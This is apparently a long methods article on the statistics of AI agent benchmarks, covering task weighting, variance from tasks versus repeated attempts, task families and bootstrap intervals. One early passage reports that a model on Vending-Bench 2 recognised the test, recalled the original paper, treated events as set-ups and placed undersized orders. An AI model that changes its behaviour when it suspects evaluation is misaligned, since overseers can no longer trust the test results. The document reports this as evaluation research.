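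More attempts would still measure performance in only one business. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, places Claude Fable 5.2 twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, although it leads the other two models by a wide margin on the Remote Labor Index. According to Andon Labs' account in that report, the model recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were set-ups, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Such a habit might lower the score by a few points in a benchmark with many different tasks, but here it affected the whole score.

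Dollar scores also have no obvious maximum. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, four times GPT-6 Astra's average. If an agent found such a strategy in one of five attempts, that attempt would contribute about $12,600 to its average.

Andon Labs has since moved from simulated businesses to real ones. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. In the individual results from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, one business accounted for 57% of GPT-6.2 Astra's losses and another for half of Fable 5.2's. Leaving out each model's worst business doesn't change the ranking, but one highly successful business easily could.

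More benchmarks are scoring agents this way. *AutoVend* (2026) lists benchmarks in which agents run online stores and a supermarket and are mostly judged by the money they accumulate. It also notes that final outcomes give little information about why an agent succeeded, so some evaluations trace gains and losses to particular actions.

### Twenty very long tasks

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives equal weight to each of its 20 software tasks, which would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours each. One task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, in another programming language. An attempt passes only if the work meets every requirement. The paper tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each task, and none passed more than 30% of attempts. The software company Arize reports 26% for the best combination, which used Claude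 Opus 4.8.

When 20 tasks have equal weights, the effective number of tasks is 20. That is fewer than the estimated 23 for the Remote Labor Index when its tasks are weighted by dollar value, so having few tasks can make a benchmark just as imprecise as skew can.

Desai and colleagues show error bars, but they calculate them from the number of attempts. At a score of 26%, 100 attempts give a standard error of 4.4 points. That understates the uncertainty about long software projects in general, unless the agent is equally likely to pass every task. If the agent always passed some tasks and always failed the others, the standard error for long software projects in general would be 9.8 points.

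For Google's Android programming benchmark, Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists GPT-6 Astra's pass rate as 28.0% on 30 long tasks, with an interval from 13.3% to 42.0%. The simple formula for 30 independent tasks gives 12% to 44%, so the published interval is about as wide as it should be if each task counts as one independent observation. Doubling SWE-Marathon's error bars would give an interval of about 17% to 35%, which looks more precise even though that benchmark has ten fewer tasks.

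Weighting SWE-Marathon's tasks by human hours would make its score less precise. For any set of weights between a and b, the design effect is at most $(a+b)^2/4ab$, or about 3.0 for a range of 40 to 400 hours. The effective number of tasks would therefore be between 7 and 20.

Benchmarks of long software projects often have few tasks, partly because they are expensive to run. Desai and colleagues list 17 tasks for FrontierSWE and 24 for MirrorCode. On SWE-Marathon, another such benchmark, a single attempt can cost hundreds of dollars, and a full set of tests costs tens of thousands.

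### How two agents swap places

The weighting rule can matter a lot in the benchmark from the previous section, which has 95 tasks worth $100 each and 5 worth $10,000 each. Suppose agent A passes 76 of the $100 tasks and one of the $10,000 tasks, while agent B passes 38 of the $100 tasks and three of the $10,000 tasks.

| Weighting rule | Effective number of tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
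| Full value | 7 | 30% | 57% |
| Value, capped at $1,000 | 35 | 59% | 47% |
| Logarithm of value in dollars | 96 | 74% | 42% |
| Equal | 100 | 77% | 41% |
| Small tasks only | 95 | 80% | 40% |
| Large tasks only | 5 | 20% | 60% |

B wins when tasks count at their full value, and A wins under the other three rules that combine all the tasks. Both results are arithmetically correct, since B earns more money and A completes more jobs.

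B's lead by value is less secure than A's lead under equal weights. If A had passed one more large task and B one fewer, A would also lead by value, 46% to 40%. A leads by 36 points under equal weights, and no change in the results on the large tasks could overturn that.

You can quickly check whether a ranking depends on the weights by counting each agent's passes among all tasks, then among tasks above each successive value. If one agent has at least as many passes as the other at every level, it will be ahead or tied under any rule that never gives a higher-value task less weight than a lower-value one. This is because any such rule is equivalent to giving every task a base weight and adding more at each higher level. In the example, A has more passes overall but B has more among the $10,000 tasks, so the ranking depends on the rule.

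### Weighting by value or by human time

A score weighted by value measures what share of the money paid for this work the agent could earn. An equally weighted score cannot measure this if agents do better on cheap jobs than on expensive ones. Value weights also stop a designer from raising a score by adding dozens of trivial tasks.

The main drawback of weighting tasks by price is variance, but the prices may also be inaccurate. In the Remote Labor Index, professionals reported their own prices, and some are estimates of what the work would cost to recreate. Mazeika and colleagues used the midpoint when someone gave a range, and did not adjust for inflation. An error in the price of a $200 project would barely matter, but an error in the price of the largest project could change the weights of all the others.

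Weighting tasks by value magnifies scoring mistakes too. A false pass on the $22,500 project would add 16 points to a dollar-weighted score, compared with 0.4 points under equal weights. Mazeika and colleagues also measure how much AI reduces the total cost of completing all the projects. Because wrongly accepted work could distort that measure, they audited every deliverable that evaluators had marked as a success.

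Even a precise dollar share would describe only the kind of work in the benchmark. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that high scores would not mean AI could fully automate the professions involved, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

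Weighting tasks by human time measures how many hours of labour an agent could replace. Hours are easier to compare than prices when pay differs between countries or professions, and they make sense for work that nobody sells. Oddly, though, a task counts for more if the professional doing it is slow.

The assumption that longer tasks are harder, which leads some people to favour time weights, doesn't always hold for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human completion time increased. Models still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they can finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours.

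If the pass rate is the same at every task length, the time-weighted and equally weighted scores have the same expected value, and the equally weighted score estimates it better because it has less variance. But it is hard to check whether the pass rate stays the same for the longest tasks. A lognormal curve fitted to the Remote Labor Index times would put only about 11 projects above 100 hours, but those projects would account for about 40% of the total hours. A flat trend across the other 190 projects is little evidence of how agents do on the longest ones.

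### Equal weights, logarithms, caps and bands

Equal weights give the most precise score for a given number of independent tasks with similar variance. The resulting score measures how often the agent succeeds on a task picked at random from the collection. Equal weights are the right choice if the designer cares about breadth, or if nobody can defend a set of prices for the tasks.

Equal weights depend on how the designer divides up the work, which I think is a more serious problem than the usual objection that they ignore importance. SWE-Marathon counts the whole Kubernetes rewrite as one task. Another designer could have made each major component a separate task and given the same project six or seven times the weight. So equal weights also imply a judgement about importance, even if the designer didn't make it deliberately.

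Logarithmic weights are a compromise that counts larger tasks only slightly more. In the example, a $10,000 task gets twice the weight of a $100 task, rather than 100 times the weight. The effective number stays at 96, almost as high as with equal weights.

With logarithmic weights, the answer depends on the unit of money. In cents, the large task would get only 1.5 times the weight of the small one. In hundreds of dollars, the small task's value is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so small tasks would not count and B would win. A designer who uses logarithms has to choose a reference value and justify it. The resulting score also has no simple economic meaning, because a sum of logarithms is not an amount of money.

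Taking logarithms of the results differs from taking logarithms of the weights. Vending-Bench 2's leaderboard lets readers switch from the ordinary average to the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the balances and converts that average back into dollars. Suppose one agent ends all five attempts with $10,000, while another ends four with $15,000 and the fifth with $100. The second agent has the higher ordinary average, $12,020 to $10,000, but its geometric mean is only about $5,500, compared with $10,000 for the first.

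The geometric mean suits someone who cares about consistency or would reinvest the money, while the ordinary average suits an owner of many machines, for whom one failure is a small part of the total. The geometric mean is very sensitive to attempts that end with a balance close to zero, and a single attempt that ends at zero makes the whole score zero.

Capping keeps the value weights but limits the largest ones. If the Remote Labor Index's prices are modelled as lognormal, a cap of $2,000 would affect about 15 projects and raise the effective number of projects from 23 to about 88. It would also leave out roughly 30% of the total value.

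Capping task values reduces variance but adds bias. The agent from the previous section, which passes 80% of $100 tasks and 5% of $10,000 tasks, has an expected share of 17% of the full value, but with a cap of $1,000 its expected score is 54%. Adding more tasks in the same proportions would narrow the interval around 54% without bringing the score any closer to 17%. A capped score is useful for tracking progress, as long as nobody presents it as a share of the full value.

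The level of the cap can also decide which agent wins. In the two-agent example, A wins with any cap below $1,900 and B wins with any cap above it, so a designer who picked the cap after seeing the results would be choosing the winner.

A benchmark can report a separate score for each length or price band instead of combining them into one number. The two agents would then score 80% and 40% on small tasks, and 20% and 60% on large ones. Readers could weight the bands to suit their own work, and they would see that the large-task comparison uses only five tasks. However, each band's score has a wider confidence interval than the overall score, and a leaderboard would still need a rule for ranking agents that lead in different bands.

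For most benchmarks, I would use the equally weighted pass rate as the headline score, show results by band beside it, and add a value-weighted total if the benchmark has credible prices. A benchmark built to estimate earnings should lead with the value-weighted total, but its designer then has to accept a wide confidence interval or add more large tasks.

### What to fix before testing

Before any agent runs, the designer should state what the headline score is meant to measure and what population the tasks represent. The weighting rule follows from those two choices. The designer should also fix any cap, band boundary or reference value for logarithms at that point, because a developer could otherwise try several and publish the most flattering result.

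An announcement of a benchmark score should include the largest task weight and the effective number of tasks. Readers who see that a dollar score over 228 projects has an effective number of about 23 will know not to take a five-point lead seriously.

About 5% of Remote Labor Index projects have no price, and Mazeika and colleagues leave them out of calculations that need one, so an agent can pass such a project without earning anything. The designer of a benchmark with repeated attempts should also decide how many attempts each agent gets, whether the score is an ordinary average or a geometric mean, and whether the figure after ± is a standard deviation or a standard error.

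## How much uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and how much from repeated attempts?

Extra attempts at each task reduce the variance from the attempts but not from the choice of tasks, so their value depends on how much variance comes from each. In most of the agent tests below, the choice of tasks accounts for at least half the variance of a single run's score, so extra attempts soon stop helping.

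### Splitting the variance

Suppose a designer draws n tasks from a population and an agent attempts each one K times. Task i has success probability $p_i$, and its observed pass rate is the share of its K attempts that pass.

The outcome of one attempt at task $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, and the average of K independent attempts has that variance divided by K. The within-task variance σ² is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the population of tasks. Luck in the attempts therefore adds σ²/K, on average, to the variance of a task's pass rate.

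With unlimited attempts, this luck would disappear and each task's observed pass rate would equal its true success probability $p_i$. These probabilities would still differ because some tasks are harder than others, and their variance is the between-task variance τ².

By the law of total variance, the two parts simply add up. There is no cross term, because luck in the attempts averages out to zero on every task, easy or hard. The score is the average of n independent pass rates, so

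$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/K}{n}$$

Miller derives this result, as do Milletarì and Kundu. For pass-or-fail tasks, τ² + σ² always equals μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average pass rate. With one attempt per task, the formula reduces to the usual μ(1 − μ)/n, which includes the uncertainty from both the choice of tasks and the attempts. If the claim is only about the tasks in the benchmark, τ² drops out and the variance is σ²/(nK).

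### A hundred tasks with one attempt or many

Take a benchmark with 100 tasks, τ² = 0.15 and σ² = 0.10, which together imply a pass rate of 50%.

| Attempts per task (K) | Total attempts | Standard error for the task population | Standard error for these 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 2 | 200 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 500 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Unlimited | – | 3.9 | 0 |

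Attempting each of the 100 tasks five times instead of once reduces the standard error for the population from 5.0 points to 4.1, but more attempts at the same tasks can't bring it below 3.9. The designer could also reach 4.1 points by adding 47 new tasks and attempting all 147 once, which takes 147 attempts instead of 500.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses the split as a single number:

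$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance of a single outcome that comes from differences between tasks, and also the correlation between two attempts at the same task. In this example it is 0.6. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on code editing, gives the design effect of repeated attempts as 1 + (K − 1) × ICC, where K is the number of attempts per task. With five attempts per task the design effect is 3.4, so 500 attempts are as informative as about 147 independent ones.

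Unlimited attempts can remove only a fraction 1 − ICC of the single-attempt variance, or 40% in this example. Miller considers a more favourable case, in which success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The ICC is then one third, so two attempts cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and unlimited attempts would cut it by two thirds.

### When tasks carry different weights

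For a weighted score, the effective number of tasks takes the place of n:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2/K}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

With the same τ² and σ², the standard error in the 95-and-5 benchmark falls from 18.8 points with one attempt per task to 15.5 with five and 14.6 with unlimited attempts.

Like Kish's formula, this one assumes that weight and success are unrelated. If agents fail the long, heavily weighted tasks more often, each task again needs its own variance, now split into two parts:

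$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \sum_i w_i^2\left(\tau_i^2+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{K}\right)$$

Here $\tau_i^2$ is the spread of success probabilities among tasks of similar length. The overall $\tau^2$ would be too large, because it also includes the predictable difference in success probability between short and long tasks.

The benefit of more attempts then depends mainly on the large tasks. The agent in the earlier example passes 80% of the small tasks and 5% of the large ones, and its score has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 16 points. With one attempt per task, we can't tell whether every large task has a 5% chance of success or the agent always passes one large task in 20 and always fails the others. In the first case, five attempts per task would narrow the interval to plus or minus 7 points. In the second, the interval would stay at 16 points.

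The formula also treats the mix of task lengths as fixed. If the designer draws the tasks at random, the score also depends on how many of them are long. For this agent, the expected score is 23% when 3 of the 100 tasks are long and 14% when 7 are.

### What repeated tests of agents have found

An analyst can estimate both parts from any test with at least two attempts per task. Writing $\hat p_i$ for the observed pass rate of task i, and S² for the variance of these pass rates across tasks,

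$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i), \qquad \hat\tau^2 = S^2-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{K}$$

The subtraction is needed because luck in the attempts also spreads out the observed pass rates. The standard error of the score is S/√n, which can be calculated without separating the two sources of variation. Separating them helps the designer decide whether to add tasks or attempts.

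Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of general assistants that use tools, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. They ran 12 combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times each on every task. Within each combination, the lowest and highest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

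Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output deterministic, did not remove the variation. In one case, two attempts at the same repair had identical reasoning for the first 93 tokens (pieces of text). One attempt then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Two other studies allow the same calculation. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent made eight attempts at each of 128 tasks. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on 35. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of a computer-use agent on 50 tasks. The agent got full credit on 42 tasks every time and never got full credit on six.

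The table gives the ICC for each case and the resulting standard errors. Some of the ICCs were calculated from published counts and standard deviations.

| Agent and test | Tasks | Pass rate | ICC | Standard error, one attempt | Standard error, unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search, GAIA Level 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 4.9 points | 2.7 points |
| GPT-5 with search, GAIA Level 3 | 26 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 9.9 | 7.8 |
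| GPT-5 with search, GAIA Level 1 | 53 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 with search, FRAMES | 50 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified, harness nano-agent | 500 | 31.4% | 0.77 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified, harness R2E-Gym | 500 | 34.4% | 0.50 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Small coding agent | 128 | 19.5% | 0.66 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Computer-use agent | 50 | 87.2% | 0.93 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

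The SWE-bench figures are rough because their standard deviations are estimated from only ten runs. Even so, the choice of tasks accounts for at least half the variance in every row except GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions. GPT-4o failed almost all of those questions, so its probability of success can't differ much between them.

GPT-5's score on GAIA Level 3 has a wide 95% interval, from 28% to 60%, because there are only 26 questions, even though each was attempted 64 times. Mustahsan and colleagues also give a formula for the standard error that divides by the total number of attempts. Here it would give 1.2 points, about a sixth of the correct value, but the intervals in their tables are evidently not based on it.

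They recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves as well. That seems too strict. If an agent had a 50% success probability on every task, the ICC would be zero, yet the average pass rate would be easy to estimate precisely. A high ICC shows that an agent gives similar results each time it tries a task, but it doesn't show that the benchmark has enough tasks.

In one session, the small coding agent made four attempts at each of its 128 tasks, or 512 in total. The standard error of its score is 1.0 point for those 128 tasks and about 3.0 points for the whole population of tasks. Treating the 512 attempts as independent gives 1.75 points, which is too high for those tasks and too low for the population.

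Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that when the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement, while a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs. These figures apply only to improvements on the same 500 tasks.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Attempts matter more when two agents take the same benchmark, because a hard task lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels out. What remains is the between-task variance of the difference in success probabilities, written $\tau_d^2$. The variance of the difference in scores is

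$$\frac{\tau_d^2+(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/K}{n}$$

Suppose both agents have τ² = 0.15 and σ² = 0.10, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks. Then $\tau_d^2$ is only 0.03. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 4.8 points with one attempt per task by each agent, 2.6 with five, and 1.7 with unlimited attempts. Five attempts nearly halve this error, but they reduced the error of a single agent's score by less than a fifth.

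Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that random variation between attempts usually adds more uncertainty to the comparison than the choice of questions does. In one example, two versions of a model trained from the same starting point were tested on SWE-bench Verified, and the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from the attempts. Less similar agents would have a larger $\tau_d^2$, so more attempts would help less.

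The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard shows how a small number of tasks can limit a ranking. Its entries have at least five attempts at each of the 89 tasks. A reanalysis of 52,104 of these attempts found that 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbouring agents were too small to distinguish from chance. The agents ranked 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%.

The ICC was between 0.5 and 0.8 in this data, so the agents were fairly consistent across attempts at the same task, and the uncertainty came mainly from having too few tasks. Treating every attempt as independent would have made the intervals about half as wide, as the design effect predicts. With five attempts per task and an ICC of 0.7, the design effect is 3.8, so the standard error would be too small by a factor of 1.9.

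The leaderboard still separates strong agents from weak ones, since only 23% of the 325 pairs of agents were indistinguishable. The reanalysis calls those pairs statistically equivalent, but failing to detect a difference is not evidence that the agents are equally good.

Wang points out that Terminal-Bench's published confidence intervals cover only random variation between attempts at the same task. For an agent with a 64% pass rate, an ICC of 0.7 and five attempts per task, such an interval would be about plus or minus 2.4 points. Including the choice of tasks widens it to plus or minus 8.7 points.

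The harness also adds variation if the claim is about the model alone. On the same leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5's scores with four harnesses span 15 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's span 4. A model may also outperform its rivals with one harness but not another, and adding tasks cannot average out that advantage.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses 30,859 attempts from 22 benchmarks. It defines reliability as the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. On the nine benchmarks it analyses individually, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability for models alone by at most 0.10.

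Those nine benchmarks had only two or three harnesses each, so the estimates are uncertain. But they suggest that anyone ranking models should try another harness before writing hundreds of new tasks.

### Scores with a hurdle

With graded scores, an attempt can fail completely or succeed to some degree. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) therefore separates whether an attempt scores clearly better than a trivial answer from how well it scores if it does. In the paper's benchmark, a coding agent has to find and operate a published scientific model, such as one that estimates the redshift of galaxies from images.

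Researchers tested 432 configurations of the agent five times on each of four tasks, for a total of 8,640 attempts. The configurations varied in the information the agent received, its reasoning, its instructions to check its work, its time limit and its model. On the three tasks where the scientific model outperformed the agent's own language model, about 54% of the variance among attempts that cleared the hurdle came from repeating the same configuration.

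This 54% is not comparable with 1 − ICC in the earlier table, because the other 46% comes from differences between configurations rather than between tasks. Four tasks are also too few to show much about how results would vary across scientific work in general.

On the galaxy task, 54% of completed attempts failed to clear the hurdle, compared with 0.5% on a task about classifying DNA sequences. Leaving out the failures lowered the share of variance due to repeated attempts from 61% to 54% overall, but raised it from 54% to 65% on a task about RNA structure. Wiedmann and colleagues report results both with and without these failures, because selecting attempts by their outcome can bias the estimate.

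The law of total variance applies here too. Suppose an attempt clears the hurdle with probability q and otherwise scores zero, and that scores above the hurdle have mean m and variance s². The variance of one attempt is then

$$q s^2 + q(1-q)m^2$$

With q = 0.8, m = 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.15 among attempts that clear the hurdle, the variance is 0.134, and 87% of it comes from whether the attempt clears the hurdle. The variance could be split the same way for a simulated business, where a few attempts collapse early and the others make very different profits. Reporting q and m separately would show whether a better average came from fewer collapses or from larger profits.

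### How many attempts to pay for

Let c be the cost of building a task and a the cost of one attempt. With K attempts per task, each task costs c + aK, so a budget B pays for n = B/(c + aK) tasks. Substituting this into the variance gives

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{(\tau^2+\sigma^2/K)(c+aK)}{B}$$

Multiplying out the numerator gives $\tau^2c+\sigma^2a+\tau^2aK+\sigma^2c/K$. Only the last two terms depend on K. One rises with K and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

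$$K=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\,c}{\tau^2\,a}}$$

More attempts per task are worthwhile when tasks are expensive to build, attempts are cheap, and the agent is inconsistent. Suppose a task costs $2,000 to build and an attempt costs $20, with τ² = 0.15 and σ² = 0.10 as before. The formula gives K = 8.2. A budget of $216,000 pays for 100 tasks with eight attempts each, for a standard error of 4.0 points. With one attempt per task, the same budget would pay for about 107 tasks, for a standard error of 4.8 points.

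The exact number isn't critical. Anything from 4 to 20 attempts per task keeps the variance within about 6% of the minimum.

Long tasks are expensive to build and run, but only the ratio of the two costs affects the best K. If a long task costs $20,000 to build and $1,000 per attempt, the best K is about 4. The same $216,000 then pays for only nine tasks, and the standard error is 14 points. Reducing it to 4.0 points would take about 109 tasks and $2.6 million. Choosing K well saves some money but cannot make up for having so few tasks.

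The best K also falls when a benchmark tests many agents, because each extra attempt per task adds a cost of a for every agent, while the designer pays to build the task only once. With 13 agents, the number tested in SWE-Marathon's paper, the best K for these long tasks would be about one, and the money saved on attempts should go into more tasks. A designer might still have agents attempt some tasks twice, since one attempt per task isn't enough to estimate σ².

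The best K is higher for comparing two similar agents. In the earlier comparison, the variance from attempts was 0.20 and the variance from tasks was only 0.03. With the cheaper tasks, and $40 for one attempt by each agent, the best K is about 18.

When the tasks already exist, c is zero and the agent should attempt every available task once before repeating any. Mustahsan and colleagues give this rule for a fixed number of attempts. If the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, spreading 400 attempts over 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than spreading them over 10. Their rule leaves out the cost of writing tasks, so it suits an evaluator choosing from a finished benchmark better than a designer creating one.

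### Families of related tasks

Task families add a third layer of variance. Let F be the number of families and b the number of tasks in each. The between-task variance then has two parts, $\tau_F^2$ between families and $\tau_T^2$ between tasks in the same family:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{\tau_F^2}{F}+\frac{\tau_T^2}{Fb}+\frac{\sigma^2}{FbK}$$

Suppose the earlier τ² of 0.15 splits into 0.05 between families and 0.10 within them, and the 100 tasks form 20 families of five. With five attempts per task, the standard error is 6.1 points instead of 4.1. Unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 5.9 points, because most of the remaining variance comes from having just 20 families.

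Clustered standard errors account for this without estimating each layer. The analyst subtracts the average score from each task's score and adds up the differences within each family. Squaring these family totals, adding the squares and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score. If two related tasks both score 0.5 above the average, their total is 1, which adds 1 to the sum of squares. Treated separately, they would add only 0.5 together. When results within a family are unrelated, the differences tend to cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one.

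Miller compares the two methods on three question-and-answer tests:

| Test | Questions | Families | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 text passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 maths problems in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 text passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

A ratio of 3.05 means the variance is about nine times as large, so DROP's 9,622 questions are only as informative as about 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H loses much less information, partly because it has only three or four questions per passage.

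Milletarì and Kundu apply the same reasoning to whole areas of business. They compared a model before and after further training on about 100 tasks in each of five areas, including retail and bank support. The improvement ranged from 3.9 points in retail to 14.5 in bank support and averaged 9.0.

Combining the standard errors they give for each area gives a standard error of about 0.5 points for that average. If the five areas are instead treated as a sample of many kinds of business, the spread between them gives a standard error of 1.7 points. The improvement is clear in both cases, but the estimate of how large it would be in a sixth area is much less precise than you would expect from about 500 tasks. The 1.7 is itself a rough estimate because it is based on only five areas.

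For coding agents, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measures the effect of taking tasks from the same repository (software project). On SWE-bench Verified, a sample of 40 tasks, 20 from each of two repositories, is about as informative as 26 tasks picked at random. Taking five tasks from each of eight repositories is at least as informative as picking 40 at random, partly because only ten repositories have five or more tasks, so eight cover most of them.

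Much of this clustering arises because tasks from the same repository tend to be similarly difficult. Once the analysis adjusts for how often other agents solved each task, the typical correlation within a repository falls to 0.012. A designer who has to take many tasks from a few repositories could therefore probably avoid much of the loss by choosing a similar mix of easy and hard tasks from each.

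## When can a bootstrap interval be trusted on a skewed score?

Confidence intervals built from a standard error usually rely on the normal curve, and each kind of score needs its own formula. The bootstrap is a popular alternative because the same steps work for almost any score. It is reliable when a benchmark has many tasks of similar weight. When a few tasks carry most of the weight, the interval can be far too narrow, or its width can have little to do with how well the agent performs.

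### Drawing new benchmarks from the old one

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, sets out the basic procedure. For a benchmark of n tasks, it works like this:

1. Draw n tasks at random from the benchmark with replacement, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the score on this resample.
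3. Repeat both steps a large number of times, often 10,000.
4. Sort the resampled scores and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

The bootstrap uses the benchmark as a stand-in for the population of tasks, so resampling its tasks imitates drawing new benchmarks from that population. Statisticians call the resulting interval a percentile interval.

The bootstrap works well for *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tool-use tasks, which reports intervals such as 78.2% ± 2.5 points from 10,000 resamples. With this many equally weighted tasks, the usual formula for a pass rate gives almost the same margin, ± 2.6 points.

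### Attempts, tasks or families

The analyst has to decide what to redraw, and the choice determines which question the interval answers.

| What each resample redraws | Question the interval answers |
|---|---|
| Attempts within each task | How much would the score change if the agent tried the same tasks again? |
| Tasks, each with all its attempts | How much would it change with other tasks from the same population? |
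| Families, then tasks, then attempts | How much would it change with other families of tasks? |

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) resamples attempts but not tasks, on the grounds that all its experiments use tasks of the same difficulty. That is reasonable for comparing versions of an agent on those tasks. But every task appears exactly once in each resample, so the interval leaves out the between-task variance τ², however many resamples the analyst draws.

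A bootstrap interval can greatly understate uncertainty if only the attempts are resampled. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, simulated a benchmark for agents that operate mobile apps. When they resampled only attempts, their 95% intervals contained the true score just 17% of the time. Also resampling the configurations (each app's data, appearance and starting screen) raised this coverage to 56%. Coverage reached 95% only when they resampled the scenarios (the tasks themselves) too.

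Redrawing attempts also requires several attempts per task. With only one, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. With two, the resampled scores have on average half the variance they should have, and with five, 80%, because the resampling treats each task's observed pass rate as its true success probability.

*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office-work agents, averages the attempts at each task and then resamples tasks. In a pilot, attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.48, which was too high to resample them as if they were independent. *BountyBench* (2025), a cybersecurity benchmark, resamples software repositories and the bounties (rewarded security flaws) they contain. Its interval estimates the success rate on a new draw of repositories and bounties. D'Oro and colleagues instead keep the apps fixed and resample only within them, because they chose the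 apps deliberately.

Resampling attempts after resampling tasks counts some of the random variation between attempts twice, because the observed pass rates already include it. With τ² = 0.15, σ² = 0.10 and five attempts per task, the interval becomes about 5% too wide. The extra width can help in a small sample. In Anglin's simulation of texts by 20 people, with about 30 texts each, resampling only people gave 92% coverage, while resampling people and then their texts gave 95%. Both methods included a small correction for extreme scores.

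Resampling whole families fails when there are only a few. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* tested the method on sets of 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Coverage was 91% when the tasks came from eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With one repository, every resample is the same, so the interval is a single point. With two, the interval runs from one repository's score to the other's, and it misses the true value whenever both scores fall on the same side of it, which happens about half the time.

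The paper's remedy is to estimate the missing correlation within repositories from earlier agents' results. It uses this correlation to calculate the design effect, then widens the ordinary interval by a factor of the design effect's square root. This returned coverage to 94–95%, even with one repository.

### A dominant task in a hundred

Suppose one task holds half the value of a 100-task benchmark and the other 99 share the rest equally. Each draw misses the dominant task with probability 0.99, so the chance that a resample leaves it out altogether is

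$$0.99^{100} = 37\%$$

Another 37% of resamples contain it once, 18% contain it twice, and 8% contain it at least three times.

If the agent passed the dominant task and about half of the others, its score is 75%. The resampled scores cluster around 50% when the dominant task is missing, 75% when it appears once, 83% when twice and 88% when three times. The 95% interval runs from about 43% to 89%.

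The lower end of that interval comes from resamples that leave the task out. No resample contains a failure on it, because the agent attempted it once and passed. If the agent had failed, its score would have been 25%, well outside the interval. Drawing a million resamples instead of a thousand would only estimate the same clusters more precisely.

Resampling also cannot produce a task that the benchmark lacks. If one task in 1,000 is large enough to dominate the total, a benchmark of 100 tasks has a 90% chance of containing none. When it contains none, the bootstrap interval is the same as if such tasks did not exist. The trading agent with rare $200,000 losses has the same problem. After 100 attempts that each earn $100, its bootstrap interval runs from $100 to $100.

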